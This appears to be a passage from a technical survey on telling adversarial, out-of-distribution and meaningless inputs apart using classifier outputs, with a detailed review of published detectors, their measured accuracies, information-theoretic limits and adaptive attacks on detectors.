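The procedure clearly does better than guessing among three equal groups, which would be right 33% of the time, but it works less well than the separate AUROCs suggest. Against BAE, the news classifier's two stages have respectable AUROCs, yet together they mislabel more than four texts in ten. The errors add up because an OOD text that the first stage misses will be mislabeled whichever answer the second stage gives. Together, the two thresholds can also wrongly flag up to 10% of normal texts.

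TF-adj scored 89% on SST-2, but a procedure that never labeled a text adversarial could have scored 96%, because only 40 of the 1,040 texts in that test were adversarial.

The result depends heavily on the attack. For the IMDB classifier, the first stage separated news articles almost perfectly. If it caught all 500 of them and about 90% of normal texts passed both thresholds, a rough calculation from the overall accuracies suggests that the second stage caught about four-fifths of the TextFooler texts but only about a quarter of the TF-adj ones.

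The second stage also depends on the attack leaving the classifier unsure, which attacks that stop once the label changes tend to do. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that adversarial texts can be confidently misclassified, and that an attacker who knows about the detector may craft stronger ones. Attacks designed with the detector in mind have a long record of success. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that broke all ten detectors it examined.

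The first stage may also flag too many inputs. Making no prediction is appropriate for a film review sent to the news classifier, but a restaurant review sent to a film-review classifier is still positive or negative, and the classifier may label it correctly.

### The same problem with images

Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained a detector on an image classifier's activations just before the final layer and its softmax probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest. For their CIFAR-10 network, these were 2,048 activations and 10 probabilities. The detector was a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best divides two groups of examples.

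The main aim was to catch every kind of error with one detector. The combined errors included misclassified photographs, corrupted ones (such as blurred or noisy images), OOD images and four kinds of attack. The detector separated them from correctly classified photographs with an AUROC of 0.97. MSP, which uses only the model's output, was almost as good for this task, with an AUROC of 0.93.

Using the output to tell the errors apart worked much less well. In a further experiment, Gorbett and Blanchard trained a separate detector for each pair of error types.

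| Pair of groups | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, activations and softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign attack and OOD (CIFAR-100) | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Fast gradient sign attack and corrupted | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Corrupted and OOD | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Misclassified and fast gradient sign attack | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Misclassified and OOD | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Misclassified and corrupted | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The first row compares adversarial with OOD images. Similar detectors separated each group from correctly classified photographs, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97. The features therefore distinguish all three groups, although Gorbett and Blanchard did not combine the detectors into one three-way classifier.

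The perfect scores for misclassified photographs are odd. Misclassified photographs should look more like OOD images than correctly classified ones do, yet the same features separated correctly classified photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only 0.97. The misclassified group also contained only 475 photographs, and some of the separation may come from how the groups were prepared.

The detectors were also trained on labelled examples of each kind of error, but a bank facing a new attack would have no labelled examples of it. When Gorbett and Blanchard left the fast gradient sign images out of training, the AUROC for detecting them as errors dropped from 0.999 to 0.82.

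The table does not show how well an observer who sees only the model's outputs could do. MSP is only one number, and Gorbett and Blanchard did not report a detector trained on all ten probabilities without the activations. Such a detector would do at least a little better than MSP if, for example, attacks tended to split the probability between two classes while OOD images spread it over several.

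The second stage of Chiang and Lee's procedure is less dependable for images, because many image attacks produce confident errors. Capelli and colleagues tested MSP against four attacks on two networks. Its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.96 for the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which they had set to give the wrong class only a slight lead. For projected gradient descent and the closely related basic iterative method, which push the image well past the decision boundary, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, little better than guessing. For OOD images, it was 0.82 to 0.90.

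Projected gradient descent can make a classifier more confident about an altered image than about an ordinary one. In Gorbett and Blanchard's tests, images altered this way had an average maximum probability of nearly 100%, against 80% for correctly classified ImageNet photographs. A detector can catch them by flagging unusually high confidence, but catching attacks that produce low confidence requires the opposite rule.

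Capelli and colleagues' method, MACS, checks whether the classes suggested by each layer follow the usual pattern for the predicted class. It raised the AUROC on the two confident attacks to between 0.78 and 0.87. However, it produces a single score for ordinary errors, OOD images and attacks, so it detects more of them but cannot distinguish between them.

### Recent detectors for images

Most recent work on images still sorts inputs into only two groups. For example, research on "robust OOD detection", such as *HALO*, aims to keep a detector that separates normal from OOD images working when an attacker alters the images.

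In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a batch of images differs from a set of clean ones. They compare how widely the activations spread and how the activations respond to added noise, and can reliably detect an attack from as few as ten altered images. They caution that the test looks for any difference in these properties, so a harmless change in the images may set it off. A flagged batch may contain both clean and altered images, and the test does not identify which are altered.

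*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses the model's layers to distinguish attacks from harmless edits. Its measure of change exceeded the normal range in at least one layer for 88% of attacked images, but for only 4% of images that had been cropped, flipped or given random noise. This distinction is useful when a camera or scanner introduces changes. The method does not address new classes, and under severe harmless shifts the detector flagged too many images until its threshold was reset on examples of the new conditions.

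Jaziri and colleagues come closest to the full task with their method, DISC. It passes an image through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. DISC takes several measurements of how the image changes along the way, including one of structure and one of similarity as people perceive it. It uses these measurements to detect a shift and classify its type. But the measurements come from a separate model that examines the image itself, so DISC's success would not show that the original classifier's outputs contain the same information.

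### What the outputs alone leave out

The first stage of Chiang and Lee's procedure needs the model's activations, so only the second stage can run on outputs alone. The second stage labels every input "adversarial" or "normal". It therefore mislabels every OOD input, and its accuracy cannot exceed 67% when the three groups are the same size. With both stages, accuracy reached 91% in the best test on the IMDB classifier.

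An observer could try to sort inputs into three groups by setting two thresholds on the maximum probability, with one group in each band. This works only if each group stays in its band. The model's confidence on OOD texts can be high or low depending on the datasets, and its confidence on adversarial images depends on the attack, so thresholds that work for one combination of datasets and attack may fail for another.

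Using more of the output could help when there are many classes, but it can't help much with the two film-review classifiers. Each has only two classes, whose probabilities sum to one, so the predicted label and its probability already determine the whole softmax output. The logits would add information about their overall level, but Chiang and Lee did not test this.

An observer who also has the texts could run them through a separate copy of BERT and score them using its second layer instead. This might work, since OOD texts stand out in such an early layer, but Chiang and Lee's experiments used only the layers of the classifier under attack. Without a substitute like this, the service can still send texts with low-confidence predictions to a person, but it would miss a film review that the news classifier confidently labels as sport.

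## Comparing predictions across altered inputs and several models

A classifier can give both an altered 3 and a clean 8 a 95% probability of being an "8", and an observer who sees only those two predictions cannot tell which image was altered. But the observer can also query the classifier on slightly changed copies of each image to see how fast the output changes around the original.

In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) give the example of a classifier that was equally confident about two photographs of everyday objects but labelled only one correctly. When they transformed the photographs in ways that kept the subject recognizable, the probabilities for the correctly labelled one stayed fairly stable, while those for the mislabelled one fluctuated.

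There is reason to expect this of adversarial images in particular, because an attack searches for a pattern of pixel changes that works on one image. Blurring or adding noise disturbs that pattern but leaves the strokes of the 3 visible. This reasoning doesn't apply to letters or static, which contain no such pattern.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the observation that images contain more detail than people need to recognize them. Their test removes some of it and measures how much the prediction changes:

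1. Query the original image and record all the softmax probabilities.
2. Make a simplified copy and query that. One way is to round every pixel to black or white. Another is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, Σᵢ |pᵢ(original) − pᵢ(simplified)|. The sum is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the classifier moves from certainty about one class to certainty about another.
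4. Repeat with other simplifications, keep the largest sum, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

Rounding and smoothing counter different attacks. Rounding reverses small changes to many pixels. For example, if an attack lowers an ink pixel from 0.9 to 0.6, the pixel still rounds to 1. Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, but smoothing removes most of the isolated specks these attacks create.

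Xu and colleagues ran nine to eleven attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each of three collections, tuning the attacks to produce confident mistakes where possible. The attacks used full knowledge of the network but not of the test. They set the thresholds using only normal images, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. The table shows the best combination of simplifications for each collection.

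| Images | Queries per input | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.0029 | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1.14 | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 1.21 | 86% | 8.3% |

The test detected some attacks far less often than average. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 98% of the images from every Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 21% from the fast gradient sign method and 55% from its repeated version, the basic iterative method. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two older attacks make changes too large for the simplifications to remove. They picked each combination for its results against these same attacks, so the rates may somewhat overstate how well the test would detect a new attack.

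"Feature Squeezing" did not test letters, noise or other OOD inputs, but its thresholds suggest how the test would treat them. On MNIST, the score exceeds the threshold of 0.0029 once squeezing the image moves about 0.15 percentage points of probability from one digit to another. Clean digits stay below the threshold because the network is almost certain about them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave printed letters an average confidence of 92%, which leaves much more room for the probabilities to shift. The test would therefore probably flag most letters as adversarial. On CIFAR-10, 57 percentage points have to move, so a photograph of an unfamiliar object could easily go unflagged.

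The test's result is harder to predict for static. Rounding turns it into black-and-white static and smoothing gives it a softer texture, and the classifier may or may not give all three versions the same label. Xu and colleagues discuss one image that means nothing to a person. Its pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51, so it looks plain grey, but rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. They expect their test to detect it easily but give no measurements.

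The thresholds also determine how much of the output an observer needs to see. A service that rounds its probabilities to whole percentages would hide the changes the test relies on for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a score above the threshold usually means the label has changed, so even an observer who sees only labels could run a rough version of the test.

### Flipping the image

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, need only two queries. They flip a photograph left to right and compare the original probabilities p with the new ones q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

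D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The flip test's score is 0 when the predictions are identical and increases as they differ more. On ImageNet, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate caught 98% of images from a Carlini–Wagner attack that aimed for a chosen wrong class and did not take the test into account. When the attack was adjusted to produce more confident errors, MSP detected it much less well, but the flip test's AUROC was still close to 1.

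This study also measured ordinary mistakes, which most work on adversarial detection ignores. Flipping changed the predictions for misclassified but unaltered photographs much less than for adversarial ones, and the two groups' scores separated fairly well. A very large change after a flip therefore points to an attack more than to an ordinary mistake. The flip test was barely better than MSP at telling ordinary mistakes from correct predictions on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.84.

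This result may not extend to OOD images, because the images behind the ordinary mistakes that Bahat and colleagues studied came from the same source as the training data. A classifier may respond to a photograph of an unfamiliar object as it does to a hard photograph of a familiar one, or it may give the photograph and its flipped copy the same confident label. Flipping an image whose pixels are all random produces more noise of the same kind, so the comparison would not flag such an image if the classifier gives all such noise the same prediction.

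The bank could not use flipping, because a mirrored 3 is no longer a proper 3. A slight zoom would suit digits better. On photographs, zooming by 5% worked about as well as flipping.

### The noise test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an image many times and check whether the logits drift towards another class. Suppose the classifier's label is a, and b is one of the other classes. The test works as follows:

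1. Compute the gap d = z_b − z_a. It is negative because a has the largest logit.
2. Add noise to the image, query again and record how much d has changed. Repeat this with fresh noise and take the average change, Δ.
3. Compare Δ with its usual value. If the same noise changes the gap for training images of class a by μ on average, with standard deviation σ, the score is (Δ − μ)/σ.
4. Do this for every other class b, and flag the image if any score exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes.

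Step 3 is necessary because noise affects some pairs of classes more than others. A noisy 4, for example, may naturally look more like a 9. The test uses only gaps between logits, so an observer can also run it on softmax probabilities if the service does not round them too heavily.

Adversarial images stand out here because of the direction in which noise moves the prediction. In Roth and colleagues' measurements, adding noise to an adversarial image raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class. The original class never became the most likely one, so adding noise and reading off the new label does not correct the prediction. Closeness to a decision boundary, the line where the label changes, does not explain the effect, since adversarial images were on average slightly farther from the nearest boundary than clean images (0.37 against 0.27).

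The noise test was evaluated mainly on projected gradient descent, an attack whose confident errors MSP could hardly detect in experiments by Capelli and colleagues. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the noise test caught between 94% and 99% of the altered images, with false alarms between 0.2% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, it caught more than 99%, with at most 1.9% false alarms. The thresholds were set partly using examples of the same attack, but the test also caught 92% of Carlini–Wagner images, which were not used to set the thresholds, with 4.8% false alarms. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes later attacks that exposed flaws in the test.

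The direction of the drift also hints at the original label. Roth and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict that label from the scores. With it, their best CIFAR-10 network labelled 93% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 96% of clean ones. For the bank, this would mean correctly labelling the altered 3 as a 3.

These comparisons take many queries. *The Odds are Odd* describes making 256 noisy copies of an image for each kind and strength of noise, then taking a majority vote. One kind at one strength therefore takes 257 queries per image, counting the original, and three kinds take 769. Using fewer copies and a single well-chosen kind of noise cuts the time about tenfold without a large loss in accuracy.

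Roth and colleagues tested no OOD or meaningless images. If a classifier labels a letter B as 8, there is no original digit class for noise to restore, so there is less reason to expect a strong drift towards one digit. But the thresholds are based on how familiar digits behave, and a letter could exceed one by reacting unusually to noise. Static would probably react least, because adding a little noise to it produces more static. If the classifier's prediction stays steady, the test passes the image as normal.

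### ODIN's temperature and input change

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, a detector designed for OOD images and also tested on noise. ODIN makes two changes to MSP. The first is to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. ODIN often uses T = 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal. For the altered 3 from earlier, with logits of 5, 4 and eight zeros, the top probability drops from 70% to about 10.04%. The tiny differences that remain are still enough to rank the images. At high temperatures, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which the LogitGap score also uses. This step requires no further queries, because an observer can raise each softmax probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results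 to sum to one.

The second change is to the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln p_max)

This reverses the fast gradient sign method by changing the input to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. Confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for OOD images that started with the same score, so the gap between the groups widens. The table compares the FPR95 of MSP and ODIN, where lower is better.

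| Training images | OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet | 35% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same photographs | 68% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise from a bell curve | 95% | 0.2% |
| 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes | The other 20 classes | 84% | 81% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters | 10% | 9% |

All rows but the last come from one type of network, DenseNet, and the gains were often smaller on another type. ODIN helps a great deal with noise and with photographs from a different collection, but hardly at all with new classes from the same collection.

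For the noise in the third row, the best temperature was 1, so the whole improvement came from changing the image. That step needs the gradient, which the observer would have to estimate from queries. The simplest way is to change one pixel value at a time and see whether the confidence rises. This takes 784 extra queries for an MNIST digit, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Changing many pixels at random in each query takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate.

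Limited image precision is another obstacle. On the CIFAR-10 network, ε was usually 0.0014. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about a third of the step between neighbouring values in an ordinary 8-bit image file. A service that accepts only such files would round the change away.

The digit classifier avoids both problems because its best setting used a temperature of 1,000 and left the image unchanged. An observer who sees precise probabilities could run that version with one query.

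Liang, Li and Srikant did not test adversarial images, but the formula suggests that a high temperature makes some of them harder to detect. The altered 3 has a low MSP because "3" scores close behind "8". Its average gap is still 4.6, only a little below the 5 it would have if "3" had also scored 0, because the average combines the small gap between "8" and "3" with eight larger ones.

### Asking several models

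An observer can send the same image to several models instead of altering it. The usual *ensemble* consists of networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Training pushes them to agree on images similar to the training images but doesn't directly control their predictions on other images. An ensemble of five networks takes five queries per input.

Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, compared ensembles with their own method, which uses *word embeddings*. These are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. They took five embeddings of each label, produced from different texts or by different algorithms, and trained one network with five output branches, each of which predicts the label's list in one embedding. The network's answer is the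 label whose five lists are closest overall to the predictions.

To detect OOD inputs, Shalev and colleagues summed the squared lengths of the five predicted vectors rather than checking whether the branches agreed. This sum tends to be smaller for unfamiliar inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network tested with photographs of scenes, FPR95 was 23% with this method, 46% with the ensemble and 50% with MSP. The ensemble beat MSP in all seven of their comparisons, but by five percentage points at most. On two of the three tests with CIFAR-100 networks, the embedding method was at most a fraction of a percentage point better than MSP. They point out that the supposedly unfamiliar images in those two tests included familiar things, such as beds in bedrooms.

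For adversarial images, the ensemble flagged an image unless all five predictions gave the same label. The images were made with the fast gradient sign method on a separate network, VGG-19, and tested on both systems. The ensemble flagged 44% of the adversarial images and 12% of normal images, while the embedding method flagged 62% and 15%, respectively. With false alarms fixed at 3%, detection of adversarial images fell to 15% for the ensemble and 29% for the embedding method.

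These rates are low partly because adversarial images often *transfer* from one model to another. If all five networks classify the altered 3 as an 8, their agreement makes the wrong label look correct. Shalev and colleagues suggest that transfer is weaker between predictors that learned different representations of the labels. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it separately. They also did not report how many of the images misled each system. If an image misled none of the predictors, they would agree on the right label and the image would count as a missed detection.

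Aldahdooh and colleagues note that attackers can deliberately try to make adversarial inputs transfer between models. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the setting that makes errors more confident also makes them transfer better, so an attacker can evade MSP and weaken an ensemble at the same time.

Shalev and colleagues did not report how often the five predictions disagreed on OOD inputs, and they did not test pure noise. Models may well disagree about letters, in which case disagreement would not distinguish letters from altered digits. Models may also make the same mistake, since several networks trained only on cars and trucks could all label the same dog a truck.

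### One input of each kind

The table lists the number of queries each test needs and the groups of inputs its designers tested it on. The query count for ODIN with estimated gradients assumes one query per pixel value, plus one each for the original and the changed image.

| Test | Queries per input | Adversarial | OOD | Noise images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature squeezing | 3 or 4 | Yes | No | No |
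| Flipping | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Noise test | 257 or more in the full version | Yes | No | No |
| ODIN, temperature only | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ODIN, estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 | 3,074 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five label representations | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

The following invented example shows the results the tests might give for the bank's four images if the classifier's only classes were the digits 0, 3 and 8. Probabilities are listed in that order.

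| Input | First prediction | After squeezing | Squeezing score | Noise score | Labels from five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean 3 | 1%, 98%, 1% | 1%, 97%, 2% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Altered 3 | 1%, 4%, 95% | 1%, 90%, 9% | 1.72 | 7 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Letter B | 4%, 6%, 90% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.60 | 2 | 8, 8, 3, 8, 0 |
| Static | 5%, 10%, 85% | 6%, 11%, 83% | 0.04 | 0.3 | 8, 0, 8, 3, 8 |

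The altered 3's noise score is based on how much noise changes the logit for "3" minus the logit for "8". This difference starts at ln(0.04/0.95), or about −3.2, and noise raises it to −1.6 on average, a change of 1.6. If the usual change for clean 8s is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is (1.6 − 0.2)/0.2 = 7.

With a threshold of 1 for squeezing or 4 for noise, either test flags only the altered 3. The five models disagree about the letter and the static but not about the altered 3, because the attack transferred to all of them. Someone could sort the inputs correctly by combining the results, treating a large change as a sign of an attack and disagreement without a large change as a sign of an OOD input.

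This scheme would fail with other, equally plausible numbers. A B without its upright stroke looks much like a 3, so if smoothing faded that stroke, the squeezed prediction might be 2%, 93% and 5%. The letter's score would then be 1.74, almost the same as the altered 3's, and the bank would wrongly correct the letter to a 3. If the attack transferred to only three of the five models, the altered 3 would produce the same kind of disagreement as the letter.

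## Different inputs that produce the same output

If the letter B and the altered 3 produce nearly the same squeezing score, a different test may still separate them, but no test can if everything the observer sees is identical for both.

A detector with output-only access applies a rule r to the model's output f(x). If two inputs a and b have the same output, then r(f(a)) = r(f(b)) for every r, so the detector flags both inputs or neither. A detector that uses random numbers flags each with the same probability q. If a is harmless and b is not, its false-alarm rate on a is q and its miss rate on b is 1 − q, which average 50% for any q.

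Computer scientists call two different inputs that produce the same output a *collision*. Whether two inputs collide depends on what the observer receives. Inputs with logits (10, 2, 1) and (2, −6, −7) produce the same probabilities, so they collide for an observer who sees only probabilities but not for one who sees logits.

A classifier with more possible inputs than outputs must give some different inputs the same output. An MNIST image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, so there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images. A classifier that returns ten 32-bit numbers has at most 2³²⁰ possible outputs, so at least 2⁵⁹⁵² images must share a single output. Finding out whether a digit ever shares an output with static takes experiments, because the count doesn't show which images share outputs.

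### The lowest possible error for two groups

Detectors usually have to separate groups of inputs whose outputs overlap only partly. Suppose a service reports its confidence as low, medium or high. Normal inputs get these answers 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and adversarial inputs get them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart two such distributions P and Q are:

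TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|

The sum runs over all outputs o. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the groups never share an output. In the example it is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

This distance determines the lowest possible *balanced error*, which is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Let P describe the normal inputs and Q the adversarial ones, and let A be the set of outputs that the detector flags. Then:

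balanced error = ½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½[1 − (Q(A) − P(A))]

The detector minimizes the error by flagging exactly those outputs that are more common among adversarial inputs than among out-of-distribution ones. Q(A) − P(A) is then the sum of the positive values of Q − P. Because P and Q each sum to one, the positive and negative values have totals of equal magnitude. Each total is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the TV, so the lowest balanced error is (1 − TV)/2.

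In the example, this gives (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40%. A detector that flags only low confidence has 20% false alarms and 60% misses, which average 40%. Flagging medium confidence as well gives 50% false alarms and 30% misses, which also average 40%. Guessing would average 50%.

The bound covers every score that a detector could compute from the output. A score such as maximum softmax probability (MSP) always gives identical outputs the same value and may also give different outputs the same value, so computing it never increases the total variation (TV) distance. Rounding the probabilities doesn't increase it either.

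A measured error also puts a lower limit on the TV. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that MSP on a CIFAR-10 network had a balanced error of 14% at the best threshold, averaged over six collections of OOD images. The average TV between the outputs for normal and OOD images was therefore at least 1 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.72. It may have been higher, since a better rule than MSP could exist.

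With three equally common groups, the best rule assigns each output to the group that produces it most often. If letters had the same confidence distribution as the adversarial inputs above, the best accuracy would be (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 40%, compared with 33% for guessing, and no rule could tell letters from adversarial inputs at all.

### How further queries relax the limit

The lowest achievable error depends on everything the observer records, so recording more can lower it. For example, if the observer also queries a smoothed copy of each image, two images that produce the same output may produce different outputs once smoothed.

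Suppose smoothing changes the label for 10% of the normal inputs and 50% of the adversarial ones, regardless of their original confidence. The TV between the two groups' pairs of outputs, before and after smoothing, is then 0.42, and the lowest possible error drops from 40% to 29%. The observer can achieve that error by flagging every input whose label changes or whose original confidence is low.

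Extra queries can't raise the lowest achievable error, because the observer can ignore the answers, but they may not lower it either. Sending the same image again adds nothing if the service always gives the same answer, and two inputs that produce the same outputs on every query still can't be told apart. The proof also assumes that the detector reads only outputs, whereas a bank clerk who looks at the picture can tell a B from a 3 even if the model gives the same output for both.

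### Images that mean nothing to a person

Random static usually got less confidence than real digits in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, but nobody had chosen that static to mislead the classifier.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would classify with high confidence, whether or not a person could recognize them. Their digit classifier had an error rate of 0.94%, but for each of the ten digits, they found static that it classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

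Static was less effective against AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. The median confidence was 22%, although the search reached at least 99% for 45 classes. Images made of regular patterns had a median confidence of 88%, about the same as real photographs. People would not recognize them, but many contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

An MSP detector can't reliably separate images like these from real ones. This is weaker than a full collision, because images with the same top probability may still differ in their other probabilities or in their logits.

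Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause is how classifiers divide the space of possible images. A classifier assigns every image to some class, so the region that belongs to a class can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. An image deep inside the region can get high confidence without looking like any of the training images.

A second model helps detect such images if the search that produced them didn't include it. Nguyen and colleagues tested pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The second network gave the same label as the first to 46% of the digit images and 64% of the ImageNet ones, but both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 27% and 6%, respectively. However, a search that targeted the average confidence of three different ImageNet networks still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the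 1,000 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues also added a class for fooling images and retrained the networks. On ImageNet, the median confidence for images found by a new search fell from 88% to 12%. On digits, new searches still reached 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining, even though fooling images by then made up a quarter of the training set. They suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

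### Model metamers

*MAME*, a study of human and machine vision, defines *metamers* as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. Because a network computes its later stages from the earlier ones, the later activations and the output also matched closely.

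Images with nearly the same logits are much closer to full collisions than images that match only in confidence, because their MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy are also nearly the same. A detector could in principle still learn from the small remaining differences.

Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories, with about 20 participants in each experiment. For all ten standard image networks they tested, people recognized fewer metamers as the matched stage got later, and for the last stages their accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. The networks classified the metamers about as accurately as the natural images.

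The result was similar for speech. Participants had to identify which of 793 words they heard, so guessing would be right 0.13% of the time. Recognition dropped sharply for metamers from the late stages of two speech networks, and these metamers sounded like noise.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered images correctly, made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but those from late stages of the network were still harder to recognize than natural images. Among 25 networks trained this way, the ones more resistant to attacks did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Defending a network against small changes therefore doesn't ensure that it can distinguish noise from photographs.

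A second model may be more useful against metamers than against adversarial images, which often transfer between models. Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognized a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people recognized them. Metamers that look like noise to people therefore tend to be unrecognizable to other networks, so a second network would often give a different answer.

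### Photographs on the same level set

A collision can also involve two images that people recognize easily. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) studied *level sets* in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. A level set contains all the images to which a model assigns the same probability for a given class.

The set of inputs that produce the same output, called a level set, is large because an image has far more values than a classifier has outputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Keeping one probability fixed generally rules out only one direction of change, which leaves 150,527 independent directions for small changes. Keeping all 1,000 ImageNet probabilities fixed rules out at most 999 directions, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

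In one example, Balasubramanian and colleagues altered a photograph of a goose until it looked like a target photograph of a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. They repeated this for about 1,000 photographs, with five targets each. The table gives the typical difference between the final image and its target as a share of the brightness range, then the network's average confidence in the original class. DeiT-S is a vision transformer.

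| Network | Difference from target | Confidence on the original photograph | Confidence on blends of original and final image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S | 1.1% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 4.6% | 0.76 | 0.73 |

When ResNet-50 gives "goose" a probability of 99% for two images, the other 999 classes share the remaining 1%, so the two sets of probabilities are almost identical. The logits for one image could still be higher overall than those for the other.

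The final image is an adversarial input because it is a terrier photograph with a small change and a wrong label. It is unusual in how it connects to the goose photograph. Balasubramanian and colleagues took images altered by ordinary attacks that aim at a chosen class and blended each with a real photograph of that class. Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in the class was high for the two original images but fell to almost zero for blends between them.

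An observer could turn this into a test by blending a suspicious "goose" with a known one and querying the model with the blend. The test should catch many ordinary attacks but would miss the terrier. It might also flag genuine photographs, because the comparison did not include blends of two ordinary photographs from the same class.

Adversarial training can make this insensitivity worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues also blended each original photograph with two of its final images at once. Average confidence in the original class was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network gave the original label to more of the blends, including some that differed from the photograph by far more than the small changes it was trained to ignore.

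### Attacks on the detector

An adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works, can deliberately create an input that produces nearly the same output as a different input. The attacker may want the detector to accept an OOD input, such as the letter B, which is then both OOD and adversarial.

The opposite attack makes the detector reject a normal input. The classifier might still label an altered 3 as a 3, but the detector would reject it, so the bank would refuse a valid cheque. Chen and colleagues describe both attacks on a self-driving car. One makes the car treat a mailbox as a stop sign, and the other makes it ignore a real stop sign.

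These attacks work by changing the groups' outputs. Suppose small changes to the input can move a model's confidence anywhere from 60% to 99% on a letter and from 80% to 100% on a digit. An attacker who controls both inputs can set both confidences to 90%, so a detector can't use confidence to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues altered normal and OOD images by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. They tested MSP, then ODIN on a network trained with *outlier exposure*. This method uses unrelated images to train a network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when an image is unfamiliar. Their method, ALOE, trains the network on altered versions of both the normal and the unrelated images. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over six OOD collections.

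| Training images | Detector | No attack | Both groups attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 0.92, 52% | 0.10, 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.99, 4% | 0.34, 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE with ODIN | 0.99, 4% | 0.93, 42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.90, 48% | 0.20, 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE with ODIN | 0.86, 58% | 0.67, 89% |
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure with ODIN | 1.00, 0.02% | 0.97, 14% |
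| Traffic signs | ALOE with ODIN | 1.00, 0.01% | 0.99, 0.7% |

ALOE recovers most of the lost AUROC on CIFAR-10, but the detector still accepts 42% of the attacked OOD images, ten times as many as without an attack. On CIFAR-100, it accepts nearly 90%.

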